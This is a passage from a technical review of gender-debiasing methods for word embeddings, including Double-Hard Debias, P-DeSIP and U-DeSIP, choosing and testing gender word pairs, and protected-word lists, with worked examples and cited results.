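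Valentini and colleagues then tested whether frequency alone could produce a gender lean. They randomly shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, so that each kept its frequency but lost its contexts, and trained word2vec and GloVe on the result. On average, frequent words still leaned towards the male side with both methods, and rare words leaned towards the female side with GloVe. They propose that this happens because the male reference words are mostly more common than the female ones, and the embedding reflects how common a word is as well as how writers use it.

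In a companion paper, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues changed the frequency of *he* directly. They deleted sentences containing *he* at random until its count fell from nearly 12 million to about 10,000, while *she* still occurred more than 3 million times. They measured a word's lean as its cosine with *she* minus its cosine with *he*. For vectors of length one, this equals the word's dot product with the vector *she* minus *he*, so the result applies directly to a gender direction made from that pair. With GloVe, *war* and *battle* came out as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* moved towards the male side. The change in frequency was much larger than the imbalance between *he* and *she* in ordinary text, but the result shows that frequency can outweigh meaning in a pair difference.

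The mismatched example applies to projection removal, with word frequency in place of weddings. If *he* minus *she* points partly towards common words, removing it pushes common and rare words in opposite directions along the true gender axis, giving some of them a gender lean that doesn't come from the text.

### Double-Hard Debias

Wang and colleagues responded by removing a frequency direction before the gender direction. Earlier researchers had found that the main directions of an embedding, the ones along which the word vectors vary most, largely reflect frequency. Double-Hard Debias uses this in four steps:

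1. Subtract the average of all word vectors from every vector, and compute the main directions.
2. Remove one of these directions from the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, apply hard debiasing, and let a clustering program sort the words into two groups. Repeat for each direction.
3. Choose the direction whose removal makes the two groups match the original male and female lean least well.
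4. Remove that direction from the whole embedding, and apply hard debiasing.

The procedure selected the second direction in the Wikipedia GloVe embedding and the eighth in the word2vec news embedding. On the GloVe embedding, the clustering program sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words correctly 62.1% of the time after hard debiasing and 55.5% of the time after Double-Hard Debias, compared with 50% by chance. This comparison favors the new method, because step 3 picks the direction that does best on the same kind of test.

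Better evidence comes from a task that was not used to make the choice. The researchers trained a program to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about people such as a physician and a secretary. On one set of these sentences, the program without debiasing scored 29.0 points higher when the right answer fitted the stereotype than when it went against it. The gap was 19.7 points with hard debiasing and 7.7 with Double-Hard Debias.

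Step 3 selects a direction because removing it weakens the gender clusters, without checking that it represents frequency, so it may carry ordinary meaning too. One set of results suggests some loss. Wang and colleagues asked a clustering program to group words into categories such as foods and animals, and scored how many words fell into the right group:

| Test set | Original GloVe | Hard debiasing | Double-Hard Debias |
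|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 55.6 | 62.3 | 59.6 |
| ESSLLI | 72.7 | 79.5 | 72.7 |
| Battig | 51.2 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| BLESS | 81.0 | 84.5 | 79.5 |

The paper describes the new method as on a par with the original embedding, which is fair for three of the four sets. But it scores below hard debiasing on all four. Each gap is small, and the ESSLLI set has only 44 words, so a few words could account for the gap there. Accuracy on analogies was nearly the same, at 70.4% compared with 70.6% for hard debiasing.

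### One direction or every difference

Mismatches can cancel across several pairs, but only if the method combines the pairs into one direction. Suppose one pair has the difference (2, 1, 0) and another has (2, −1, 0), because weddings are more strongly tied to the female word in one and to the male word in the other. The main direction of the two is (1, 0, 0), and removing it from *cake* leaves (0, 1, 2). If the method instead removes every combination of the two differences, it removes the whole plane of gender and weddings, and *cake* becomes (0, 0, 2), which is as bad as regression on the whole words without a penalty.

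Bolukbasi and colleagues use a single direction, but mention that Benjamin Schmidt had proposed in 2015 to remove several, one for each pair. DeSIP also uses every pair difference. Using them all removes gender information that a single direction misses, but it also removes every mismatch in meaning between the paired words. With 20 pairs in 300 dimensions, a word pointing in a random direction would lose about 7% of its squared length, and with 11 pairs about 4%. Words related to the mismatches would lose more.

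### The causal reasoning behind DeSIP

DeSIP borrows its logic from *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017), which deals with decisions about people. It defines two types of variable that a protected attribute, such as gender, influences. A *proxy*, such as an applicant's name, is closely related to the attribute and should not affect the decision. A *resolving variable* passes on an influence of the attribute that one accepts as legitimate. At Berkeley, for example, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, and a slightly higher rate once researchers adjusted for department. Someone who accepts the choice of department as a fair reason for the gap treats it as a resolving variable.

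To remove the influence of a proxy P, one imagines setting P by hand, which cuts its connection with gender, and requires that the decision should not depend on the value chosen. Suppose that a feature X equals αA + βP plus noise, where A is gender, and that the decision is R = λ₁P + λ₂X. Raising P by one unit changes R by λ₁ directly and by λ₂β through X. The two effects cancel if λ₁ = −λ₂β, and the decision becomes

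R = λ₂(X − βP)

The decision can still use X, minus what the proxy contributed to it.

Ding and colleagues carry this over to word vectors. They arrange the embedding into five matrices, each with 300 rows:

| Matrix | Columns | Role |
|---|---|---|
| D | differences of the "pure gender" pairs, such as *he* − *she* | gender itself |
| P | differences of the pairs from Zhao and colleagues' lists, such as *bride* − *bridegroom* | proxy for gender |
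| Z | adjectives and nouns with a high average cosine with D | resolving variable |
| Y | the 50,000 most frequent words | words to debias |
| X | the remaining words | source of other meaning |

As in HSR, the 300 numbers in each vector serve as 300 observations. DeSIP has two versions. P-DeSIP uses the proxies in P, and U-DeSIP uses Z when no list of proxies is available.

### How P-DeSIP works

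In the causal graph of P-DeSIP, gender (D) influences the proxies (P) and the other words (X), the proxies influence X and the words to debias (Y), and X influences Y. The corresponding equations are

P = Dα₀ + e₁
X = Dα₁ + Pα₂ + e₂
Y = Pβ₁ + Xβ₂

where the α and β terms are matrices of weights, and e₁ and e₂ are whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Substituting the second equation into the third gives

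Y = P(β₁ + α₂β₂) + Dα₁β₂ + e₂β₂

Setting P by hand should make no difference to Y, so the first term has to vanish, which requires β₁ = −α₂β₂. What remains equals (X − Pα₂)β₂, the same form as the decision rule above. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Regress X on D and P to estimate α₁ and α₂.
2. Regress Y on P and X to estimate β₁ and β₂.
3. Compute the fitted vectors Ŷ = (X − Pα₂)β₂.
4. Compute the residual Y − ΠY, where Π = D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ. Multiplying by Π gives the part of a vector that combinations of the columns of D can produce, so the residual is each word without that part.
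5. Add the residual to Ŷ.

The regressions have far more predictors than observations. Ding and colleagues therefore use partial least squares, which first condenses the predictors into a few combinations that vary together with the outcome. They also discard most of X beforehand. A word stays in X only if its correlation with at least one word in Y reaches 0.92, which limits X to near-duplicates of frequent words. (For U-DeSIP the threshold is 0.80.)

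The number of combinations matters as much as α does in HSR. Even in step 1, D and P together have about 240 columns, and ordinary regression on 240 unrelated predictors would by chance explain around 80% of any vector with 300 entries. The paper gives the two thresholds but not the number of combinations, so anyone repeating the work has to choose it.

Kilbertus and colleagues warn that if gender influences both the proxy and X, regressing X on the proxy alone mixes the proxy's effect with that of gender. Including D in step 1 addresses this problem. DeSIP departs from their procedure in step 2. They impose the condition on the weights before fitting the model, whereas DeSIP fits the weights without it, then discards β₁ and keeps the β₂ estimated in the same regression.

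### What the residual adds twice

Ding and colleagues add the residual on the grounds that Ŷ, as a descendant of D in the causal graph, keeps no information from outside the span of D (the set of all linear combinations of its columns). But a variable that gender influences can also contain other information. Ŷ does, since it equals Dα₁β₂ + e₂β₂, where e₂ is the part of the words in X that neither gender nor the proxies explain.

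Splitting the output into the parts inside and outside the span of D makes the consequence clear:

Ŷ + (Y − ΠY) = ΠŶ + (I − Π)(Y + Ŷ)

Outside the span of D, the output is the full original word vector plus the fitted vector, so the method counts some meaning twice. For example, suppose D contains only the gender axis and the regressions fit *cake* as (0.1, 0.6, 1.5). The residual is (0, 1, 2), and adding the fitted vector gives an output of (0.1, 1.6, 3.5).

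How much this matters depends on how evenly the regressions fit the different parts of a word's meaning. Cosines ignore length, so doubling every entry except gender would leave the relations between topics unchanged. Here the wedding entry has grown by 60% and the last entry by 75%, so *cake* has become slightly less about weddings, relative to its other content. If the regressions explained nothing, Ŷ would be zero and P-DeSIP would only remove the span of D. If they reproduced *cake* perfectly and the proxies had no effect, the output would be (0.3, 2, 4), which keeps the original gender entry but halves its weight relative to the rest.

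The residual also brings back much of what the intervention had removed. Step 3 strikes out the term P(β₁ + α₂β₂), but the residual comes from the original Y, which still contains it, and step 4 takes away only the part inside the span of D. If the regressions fit exactly and e₂ is at right angles to D, the final output is

Dα₁β₂ + 2e₂β₂ + (I − Π)P(β₁ + α₂β₂)

The last term is the influence of the proxies outside the span of D. For a mismatched *bride* and *bridegroom*, with a difference of (2, 1, 0), the part outside the span is (0, 1, 0), the wedding meaning a user would want to keep. For *grandmother* and *grandfather*, it would include the link with babysitting. The residual therefore protects meaning, as Ding and colleagues intended, but it does so by undoing part of the causal adjustment. They acknowledge that their construction of this step is "rather intuitive and requires more rigorous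 justification".

An easy way to count everything once would be to keep only the part of Ŷ inside the span and add the part of Y outside it. This gives ΠŶ + (I − Π)Y, which for *cake* is (0.1, 1, 2). The regressions would then affect only how much gender a word keeps.

### How U-DeSIP works

U-DeSIP has the same causal graph with Z in place of P, and the equations change accordingly:

Z = Dγ₀ + ε₁
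X = Dγ₁ + Zγ₂ + ε₂
Y = Zθ₁ + Xθ₂

This time the influence of gender through Z is acceptable and the rest is not. Setting Z by hand to some value z and substituting gives

Y = z(θ₁ + γ₂θ₂) + Dγ₁θ₂ + ε₂θ₂

The middle term must be zero for Y not to depend on gender. Ding and colleagues therefore set θ₂ to zero, so the fitted vectors are Ŷ = Zθ₁. The algorithm regresses Y on Z and X, keeps only the part that comes from Z, and adds the same residual as before.

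Setting θ₂ to zero discards everything X contributes, whether or not it relates to gender. Kilbertus and colleagues discuss this problem and suggest that, if the model can use the protected attribute itself, it can subtract the attribute's direct effect and keep the rest of X. This is possible for word embeddings because D is available, and the fitted vectors could be Zθ₁ + (X − Dγ₁)θ₂. U-DeSIP instead relies on the residual to restore what is missing, which again counts part of it twice.

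The choice of Z is a weaker point. A resolving variable is supposed to have a connection with gender that people have judged acceptable, but U-DeSIP selects adjectives and nouns because they correlate with gender. That rule could admit a stereotyped word such as *nurse* as readily as *pregnant*. Ding and colleagues justify the arrow from Z to X by saying that every English adjective has an adverb form, which is not true of *big* or *tall*. They call their selection of Z "rather heuristic" and expect prior knowledge about suitable words to improve it. They also note that both versions assume linear relationships, and that choosing proxies and resolving variables for other biases, such as racial ones, may take a lot of work.

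Their experiments do not test step 4 of P-DeSIP on its own. That step only removes the pair differences in D and needs no proxies, resolving words or causal graph, so without testing it separately it is hard to tell how much the causal part contributes. P-DeSIP and U-DeSIP use different regressions and share only the residual, yet they score almost the same on most of the tests, which suggests that subtracting paired words accounts for most of their performance.

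## Choosing the pairs and testing the direction they give

Users of methods that subtract paired words must choose the pairs, and two sensible choices can give quite different gender directions. Most research on this choice measures how far words lean towards one gender rather than debiasing them, but its results also apply to debiasing. If *surgeon* leans male along *he–she* and female along *man–woman*, removing the first direction moves it towards the female side, while removing the second moves it towards the male side.

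### What each kind of pair brings with it

Pronouns such as *he–she* and *himself–herself* are the simplest candidates. They don't refer to a job, family role or occasion, and they are so common that chance has little influence on their vectors. But English has only a few of them, and *he* is usually much more frequent than *she*. A list labelled "pronouns" may also contain other words. The one in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) has six pronouns and 16 other words, such as *grandfather*, *aunt* and *girl*.

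General words for people, such as *man–woman*, *boy–girl* and *male–female*, are also common, but these pairs differ in the ages they refer to and in how they are used. In *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, Sedoc and Ungar (2019) consider *male–female* a poor pair because writers rarely use these words to refer to people. Writers use them for animals, or to mark an exception, as in *the male model*.

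Kinship terms have close counterparts by definition, and there are enough of them to make a dozen pairs. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's cancels the family meaning they share, but it doesn't remove a stronger link between mothers and childcare or the use of *father* for priests.

Pairs of job titles, such as *policeman–policewoman*, are close to the occupation words that users usually want to correct. A direction made from them may capture a contrast between men and women at work that pronouns miss. However, the two forms often differ in frequency and use, as these two do.

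Event words such as *bride–bridegroom*, and words with several senses, are the weakest basis for the gender direction. A mechanical filter can easily leave them in. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), a paper on debiasing language models, shortens a longer list by keeping only the words that the model stores as a single unit. The shortened list still includes *bride*, *dowry* and *convent*, as well as *chick*, *cow* and *miss*, which is also a verb. *Lady* and *ladies* appear four times each. Such words are more useful for testing whether a direction made from plainer pairs distorts the meanings of words about weddings or farming.

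First names are plentiful and can replace one another in a sentence, but they also reflect a person's generation, ethnicity and religion, and carry associations with famous people. No woman's name is the natural counterpart of *John*, and some names, such as *Pat*, are used for both sexes. Results also depend on which names a researcher picks. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, found that the male names in a short list from earlier research lay closer to words about work and the female names closer to words about family. The two groups hardly differed when they used a much larger list of baby names.

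### The choice of list in whole-word removal

Subtraction removes much of this extra meaning, so the choice of words should matter more to a method that uses whole vectors. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, tested such a method with several lists. Along each main direction of the listed words, it multiplies an ordinary word's component by

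c / (σ + c)

where σ is the average squared component of the listed words along that direction, and the user sets c. This is the same formula as in HSR, except that σ is an average and s² is a sum, so a longer list does not by itself strengthen the correction.

To measure the remaining bias, they used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two groups of words, such as career words and family words, by how much closer each lies to male words than to female ones. A score of zero means no difference, and a negative score means that the usual association has reversed. In a GloVe embedding, the results were:

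| Words compared | Original | Pronouns and kinship terms | Long mixed list | First names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.78 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Maths and arts | 1.09 | 1.04 | −0.52 | 0.20 |
| Science and arts | 1.34 | −0.20 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

No list works best on every test. The pronouns and kinship terms remove nearly all of the career bias but almost none of the maths bias. Scores after hard debiasing, which uses a single direction, varied by no more than 0.07 across the same three lists on any of these tests. Hard debiasing was therefore much less sensitive to the choice of list, but it also removed much less bias on the career and family test, where it left a score of 1.24 with each list.

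Sedoc and Ungar's work suggests why whole vectors are so sensitive. They studied ELMo and BERT, two language models that give a word a new vector each time it occurs, so even two words supply enough vectors to compute main directions. The vectors for *man* and *woman* separated cleanly along the first direction. When Sedoc and Ungar added *boy* and *girl*, the first direction separated adults from children. When they added *Mary* and *John*, it separated names from ordinary nouns. Removing either of the last two directions would take out age or word type and leave most of the gender.

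Subtracting within pairs largely prevents this, because *man* minus *woman* and *boy* minus *girl* each compare people of about the same age. But Sedoc and Ungar's warning about unequal lists still applies. If a user adds 100 pairs of first names to five pairs of pronouns, the names dominate the main direction. They recommend processing each type of word separately, then combining the results with equal weight.

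### How well ten standard pairs agree

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) used each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten word pairs separately to decide whether each of 320 occupations in the news embedding leaned male or female. They measured the agreement between pairs with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

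Kappa was 0.45 when they scaled the vectors of a pair's two words to length one and took the occupation's dot product with their difference, and 0.42 when they scaled the difference itself to length one. It fell to 0.29 when they instead counted how many of the occupation's 100 nearest neighbours leaned each way. By either dot-product measure, only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way with all ten pairs. *Surgeon*, for example, leaned male with *he–she* and female with *man–woman*.

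They also tested each pair in three other ways. They compared its results for the occupations with those of its capitalised form, such as *He–She*. They checked whether it assigned the expected gender to 58 words for stereotyped traits, such as *assertive* and *compassionate*, and to 26 animal words, such as *hen* and *rooster*. The kappa values below come from the first measure:

| Pair | Capitalised form | Stereotyped traits | Animals |
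|---|---|---|---|
| *he–she* | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| *his–her* | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| *himself–herself* | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| *man–woman* | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| *boy–girl* | 0.49 | −0.08 | 0.54 |
| *male–female* | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| *father–mother* | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| *son–daughter* | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| *guy–gal* | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| *John–Mary* | 0.32 | −0.03 | 0.54 |

*He–she* does best overall. *Father–mother* does poorly on the animals but best on the traits, perhaps because writers also associate many of them, such as *gentle* and *tender*, with mothers. *Male–female* does hardly better than chance on the animals, although people often use these words for animals. The trait list dates from 1974, so a low score on that test may only mean that newer text does not repeat the stereotype.

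Much of the disagreement arises because the difference vectors of the ten pairs point in different directions. Zhang and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.5 between them, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Parallel vectors would have a cosine of 1. Differences between random words had a mean cosine of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the ten pairs clearly have something in common.

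To see what this means for debiasing, let d₁ and d₂ be two pair differences of length one with a cosine of 0.5. Removing d₁ from d₂ leaves

d₂ − 0.5 d₁

Suppose a typical pair difference has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with *he* minus *she*. Removing only the *he–she* direction leaves a vector with squared length 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so about 87% of the original length remains. Some of the remainder is gender that *he–she* missed, and some is age, style or another mismatch that the user should keep, but the calculation cannot separate them.

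An angle of 60 degrees also makes frequent sign changes likely. If word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two gender directions 60 degrees apart would give opposite signs to a third of all words (60/180). That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33, not far below the 0.42 and 0.45 that Zhang and colleagues observed.

Combining the pairs gives a direction closer to each pair's difference than another single pair would. Suppose ten pair differences of length one all have cosines of 0.5 with one another. Their main direction then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55% of their total squared length, and each difference has a cosine of √0.55 ≈ 0.74 with it. Removing this direction leaves each difference with 67% of its length, while removing the direction of another single pair leaves 87%.

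Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, reached a more favourable conclusion about 23 pairs. They measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing, and mostly found values of at least 0.7, the usual threshold for acceptable consistency. But alpha rises with the number of items. For n pairs whose scores vary equally and have an average correlation of r,

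alpha = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 is enough for an alpha of 0.7, so the two papers are compatible. The average over many pairs can be fairly stable even when single pairs often disagree, which is a good reason to use more than one pair.

Du and colleagues also trained the same embeddings 32 times with different random starting points. Scores from singular pairs, such as *boy–girl*, varied less between runs than scores from plural pairs, such as *boys–girls*. This is a reason not to add plurals just to lengthen a list, as Ding and colleagues do with six pairs in their "pure gender" list.

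### Shuffled pairs and separable lists

*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 lists of words that researchers had used to represent concepts such as "female" or "career" in 18 papers on bias. Seven of the papers reused words from earlier work on bias. Antoniak and Mimno then tested how the choice and pairing of words affected the results.

In one test, they shuffled the partners in the ten pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues, producing pairs such as *herself–man*, *daughter–he* and *gal–John*. They compared the two sets in embeddings of New York Times articles from spring 2016. With the original pairs, one direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other. With the shuffled pairs, no direction stood out, although two of the ten pairs, *mother–father* and *female–male*, stayed intact.

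Shuffling the pairs does not change the sum of the differences, which is always the sum of the female vectors minus the sum of the male vectors. Any pairing therefore gives the same gender direction if that direction is the average difference and the differences are not rescaled. A user who instead takes the main direction of the differences needs sensible pairs, because good pairing reduces other contrasts, such as the one between a reflexive pronoun and a noun in *herself–man*.

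A dominant direction is some evidence, but not proof, that the pairs capture the intended concept. For words about social class, Antoniak and Mimno found that shuffled pairs gave a stronger first direction than natural ones such as *richest–poorest*. In the New York Times embeddings, even the properly paired gender words gave a direction strongly associated with baseball. The words furthest towards the male end were *his*, *himself*, *Syndergaard* (a pitcher for the New York Mets), *baseball* and *pitching*. The cosine between *baseball* and the direction was 0.36 in absolute value, almost as large as the 0.39 for *himself*. Projection removal would therefore take away 0.36², or 13%, of the squared length of *baseball*. None of the ten pairs is about sport, so the association comes from the text used to train the embeddings. A list that works well in one embedding may therefore perform poorly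 in another, especially one trained on a small body of text.

Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well a direction separates the two lists that define it. They subtracted the average vector of one list from that of the other, ranked the whole vocabulary along the result, and compared the average ranks of the two lists. This coherence score runs from 0 to 1. In embeddings of Wikipedia articles, it was 0.909 for a list of female kinship terms and pronouns (*sister*, *mother*, *aunt*, *grandmother*, *daughter*, *she*, *hers*, *her*) paired with its male counterpart. It was only 0.375 for a list that begins with *countrywoman*, *sororal* and *witches*. According to the appendix, this list comes from Zhao and colleagues. Yang and Feng used the same list for HSR.

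The low score means the male and female words of the long list overlap considerably, even along a direction built to separate them. This weakens the case for treating their whole vectors as a record of gender. Rare words such as *sororal* probably contribute to the overlap, because a program has few contexts from which to learn their vectors. Any two lists on sufficiently different topics would score well, as career and family words do at 0.933, so a high score does not prove that a direction captures only gender.

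Van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, wrote new code for these experiments and reproduced most of the results. In their New York Times embeddings, the short list of kinship terms and pronouns scored 0.968, whereas male and female first names scored 0.093. Antoniak and Mimno had reported that the first direction explains less of the variation when the two lists are more similar, but this pattern was almost absent or slightly reversed in two collections of book reviews. Van der Togt and colleagues released their code as a toolkit for running the same tests on users' own lists and embeddings.

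### What removing the pairs guarantees

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved what projection removal achieves under ideal conditions. Word2vec and GloVe approximate a table M whose entries depend on how often two words occur together. They call a word w unbiased with respect to a set of pairs if, for every pair (x, y) in the set, M has the same entry for w with x as for w with y. For example, *door* is unbiased with respect to *male–female* if its entries with *male* and *female* are equal.

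The proof has three steps:

1. If the embedding reproduces M exactly, the entry for w and x is w·x̃, where x̃ is the vector of x as a neighbouring word. The entries for x and y are equal when w·(x̃ − ỹ) = 0.
2. Under the ideal conditions, each neighbour vector is the ordinary vector times the same number λ, so w·(x̃ − ỹ) = λ w·(x − y).
3. Removing the span of all the pair differences makes w·(x − y) zero for every pair, so the entries become equal.

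The result is the same as training on text without such bias, but this is guaranteed only for the pairs in the set. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that removing *man* minus *woman* may leave a word biased with respect to *policeman–policewoman*, because the two differences need not be the same. They suggest that this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still sort words by gender after debiasing.

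This is also their argument for removing the whole span instead of one principal component. Removing a single component usually leaves part of every pair difference in place, so w·(x − y) may be nonzero for every pair. In the calculation with ten pairs, 67% of each difference remained.

Using the span, like using DeSIP, loses every mismatch within the pairs, because "unbiased" in this definition covers acceptable associations too. The span is therefore a reasonable choice for a few plain pairs, but a poor one for a list with many event words and words with double meanings.

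Real embeddings also do not meet the conditions. No embedding with 300 numbers per word reproduces the table exactly. Step 2 relies on an earlier result for pairs that all have the same difference vector. If real pairs did, their span would be a single direction and there would be no choice to make. The proof applies to vectors at their original lengths, so Ethayarajh and colleagues advise against scaling them to length one first. Hard debiasing does scale them, which can correct a mismatch in length within a pair. The proof does not show whether keeping the original lengths or correcting the mismatch matters more in a real embedding, so both versions are worth running.

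Ethayarajh and colleagues measure bias with one principal component, because the sign of a word's dot product with a single direction shows whether the word leans male or female. They expected the choice of pair to matter little as long as the pairs' difference vectors are roughly the same, and predicted that replacing *man–woman* with *king–queen* would have "a negligible impact". Zhang and colleagues tested this replacement and found that 91 of the 320 occupations, or 28%, switched from leaning male to leaning female or the reverse.

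### How many directions to remove

A user can also remove the first few principal components of the pair differences, which removes more than one direction but less than the whole span. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) tested this in GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings. The first component explained about 48% of the variance in the differences, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. These figures are close to what one would expect from the cosines of Zhang and colleagues. Ten differences with pairwise cosines of 0.5 would give 55% for the first component and 75% for the first five.

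Removing the first component brought the average lean of neutral words along the gender direction close to zero, and removing more hardly changed it. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more components were removed. Words also kept fewer of their original nearest neighbours with each removal. The average distance that words moved grew too, but it had to, because each component removed takes away another part of the vector, at right angles to those already removed. The change in neighbours is therefore better evidence of damage, though it does not show whether a word lost a stereotyped neighbour or a useful one.

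In the reproduction by van der Togt and colleagues, the second component from their New York Times embeddings had words such as *legislature*, *bill* and *senate* at one end and *cooking*, *wonderful* and *clothes* at the other. Removing it would mostly affect words about politics and everyday life. Anyone who wants to remove more than one direction should therefore first look at the words at both ends of each component.

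Kresin and colleagues computed each difference as the male word minus the female word, and assumed that the differences were "zero-mean centered across pairs". Their paper leaves unclear whether they subtracted the average. If they did, they would have lost the gender direction, as can happen with standard software for principal component analysis.

For example, if the first entry of each vector represents gender and the second represents weddings, the main direction of the differences (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) is gender. Subtracting their average, (2, 0, 0), from each leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so the main direction becomes weddings. Removing that direction from *cake*, at (0.3, 1, 2), gives (0.3, 0, 2), which keeps the gender and loses the wedding meaning.

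Centring also removes the shared direction from the ten differences that have cosines of 0.5. This takes away 55% of their total squared length and leaves nine equally strong directions of disagreement, so the first component would explain only 11% of what remains. Kresin and colleagues report 48%, which suggests that they did not subtract the average, although real pairs disagree less evenly and could give more than 11% even with centring. Anyone reusing the method can check this by computing the cosine between the first component and the average pair difference. It should be close to 1 or −1 without centring, and is likely to be much closer to 0 with it.

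### An order of checks

Sutton and colleagues tested five pronoun pairs as sources for their gender direction. For each pair, they removed the difference between its two words from a GloVe embedding, then measured how far apart the two words remained in each of a separate set of gendered pairs from WordNet. Removing the *himself–herself* difference brought the words in the WordNet pairs closest together, so they used it as the gender direction.

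Removing this direction left no significant correlation between the gender associations of 62 occupations and the share of men in those jobs in Britain. It also shrank the gap between male and female names in their association with work and family, by 37.5% for the short list of names and 66% for the long one. The chosen pair was the best of five, but much of the gap remained.

Selecting a direction on held-out pairs has a weakness, because the direction can bring *bride* and *bridegroom* together partly by removing a difference in how strongly the text ties each to weddings. It therefore helps to measure the direction's dot product with the pair's average as well. This average mainly represents what the two words share, so a direction that represents only gender should have a small dot product with it. If two candidates bring the held-out words about equally close, the one with smaller dot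 products with the pairs' averages is likely to do less damage.

A user can combine this with the other tests in the following order:

1. Start with singular pronouns, kinship terms and general words for people. Set aside event words, job titles and words with several senses as held-out pairs. Remove repeated entries, and check how often both words of each pair occur in the training text.
2. Compute the cosine of each pair difference with the average of the others, with every difference running from female to male. If ten pairs all had cosines of 0.5 with one another, this figure would be 0.67. Look closely at any pair far below the rest.
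3. Compute the main direction without centring across pairs, and confirm that it is nearly parallel to the average difference. Then shuffle the partners and repeat. If the first component is no weaker than before, the original pairing has added little.
4. List the ordinary words furthest along the direction at each end. Stereotyped occupations are what one would expect. If *baseball* or *honeymoon* is among them, find out which pairs are responsible by leaving each one out in turn. If the word stays whichever pair is missing, the cause is probably in the training text, and changing the list may not help.
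5. Compare the remaining candidates on the held-out pairs, using both the distance between the two words and the dot product with their average. Keep some held-out pairs back for a final test, because choosing the best of many candidates flatters the winner.
6. Leave out one pair at a time again, and record which of the words to be corrected change from a male to a female lean or the reverse. If *surgeon* does so, the pairs do not establish which way to move it.
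7. Remove a second component only if the words at its ends are mainly gendered and its removal brings the last held-out pairs closer together.

Analogies are a poor substitute for these checks, because a direction that represents gender badly can still produce plausible ones. Zhang and colleagues showed that when two words are as similar as *man* and *woman*, which have a cosine similarity of 0.77 in the news embedding, analogy arithmetic tends to return a close neighbour of the third word, whatever the relation. For example, "Man is to apple as woman is to what?" gives *apples*. They argue that *homemaker* appears as the counterpart of *computer programmer* for the same reason, since those two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.50.

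## Deciding which words to change and which to leave alone

Once a user has found a gender direction, they must choose which words to remove it from. *Nurse* should lose its lean towards *she*, but *waitress* should keep it. A list of gendered words can therefore also be used to protect those words from neutralising. A few plain pairs are enough to find the direction, but a protected list should contain every gendered word in the vocabulary, including *bride* and *policewoman*. The software that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues released takes three separate inputs: the pairs for the direction, the words to protect and the pairs to equalise.

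### From 218 protected words to 6,449

Bolukbasi and colleagues began with 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases from the news embedding. They picked out those whose WordNet definitions contain a word such as *female*, *man*, *daughter* or *husband*, then reviewed the list by hand. For example, they dropped *mating*, whose definition mentions a male and a female. They also dropped clothing words such as *vest*, because people of any gender can wear the clothing. When in doubt, they treated a word as neutral, a strict rule they chose with web search in mind. This left 218 words.

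The list is uneven. It includes *deer* and *lion*, and it often has the female word without the male one. For example, it has *waitress*, *actress*, *hostess*, *bride* and *witch* but not *waiter*, *actor*, *host*, *bridegroom* or *wizard*. It omits both *policeman* and *policewoman*.

The full embedding has 3 million entries, too many to check by hand. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore trained a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups of vectors, to tell the 218 hand-selected gendered words from the rest of the 26,377. They ran it on all the other entries, and it added 6,231 words to the list, for a total of 6,449. Because they didn't run it on the 26,377, it could not restore a common gendered word that the hand selection had missed.

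A program that called every word neutral would be right 99.2% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy of well over 99% means little. Its F-score, which combines the share of gendered words it finds with the share of its "gendered" labels that are correct, was only 0.627. If those two shares were equal, it would miss 37% of the gendered words, and 37% of the words it labelled as gendered would be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues also report an accuracy of 95.12% when gendered and neutral words count equally. If it were that accurate in each group, the classifier would label about 207 gendered words correctly but also label about 1,280 neutral words as gendered.

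If the classifier misses a gendered word, the program neutralises that word. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) point out in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* that a stereotyped word keeps its stereotype if the classifier mistakes it for a gendered one.

### What happens to a word that the list misses

Suppose vectors have two entries, for gender and hospitality, with *hostess* at (0.6, 0.8) and *host* at (−0.6, 0.8). If neither word is on the protected list, neutralising and rescaling turns both into (0, 1), and the embedding no longer distinguishes them. If only *hostess* is on the list, *host* becomes (0, 1) and the difference between them is (0.6, −0.2), which is still mostly in the gender entry. Neutralising only the male word may be what a user wants for *host*, since people use it for any gender, but it is wrong for *bridegroom*.

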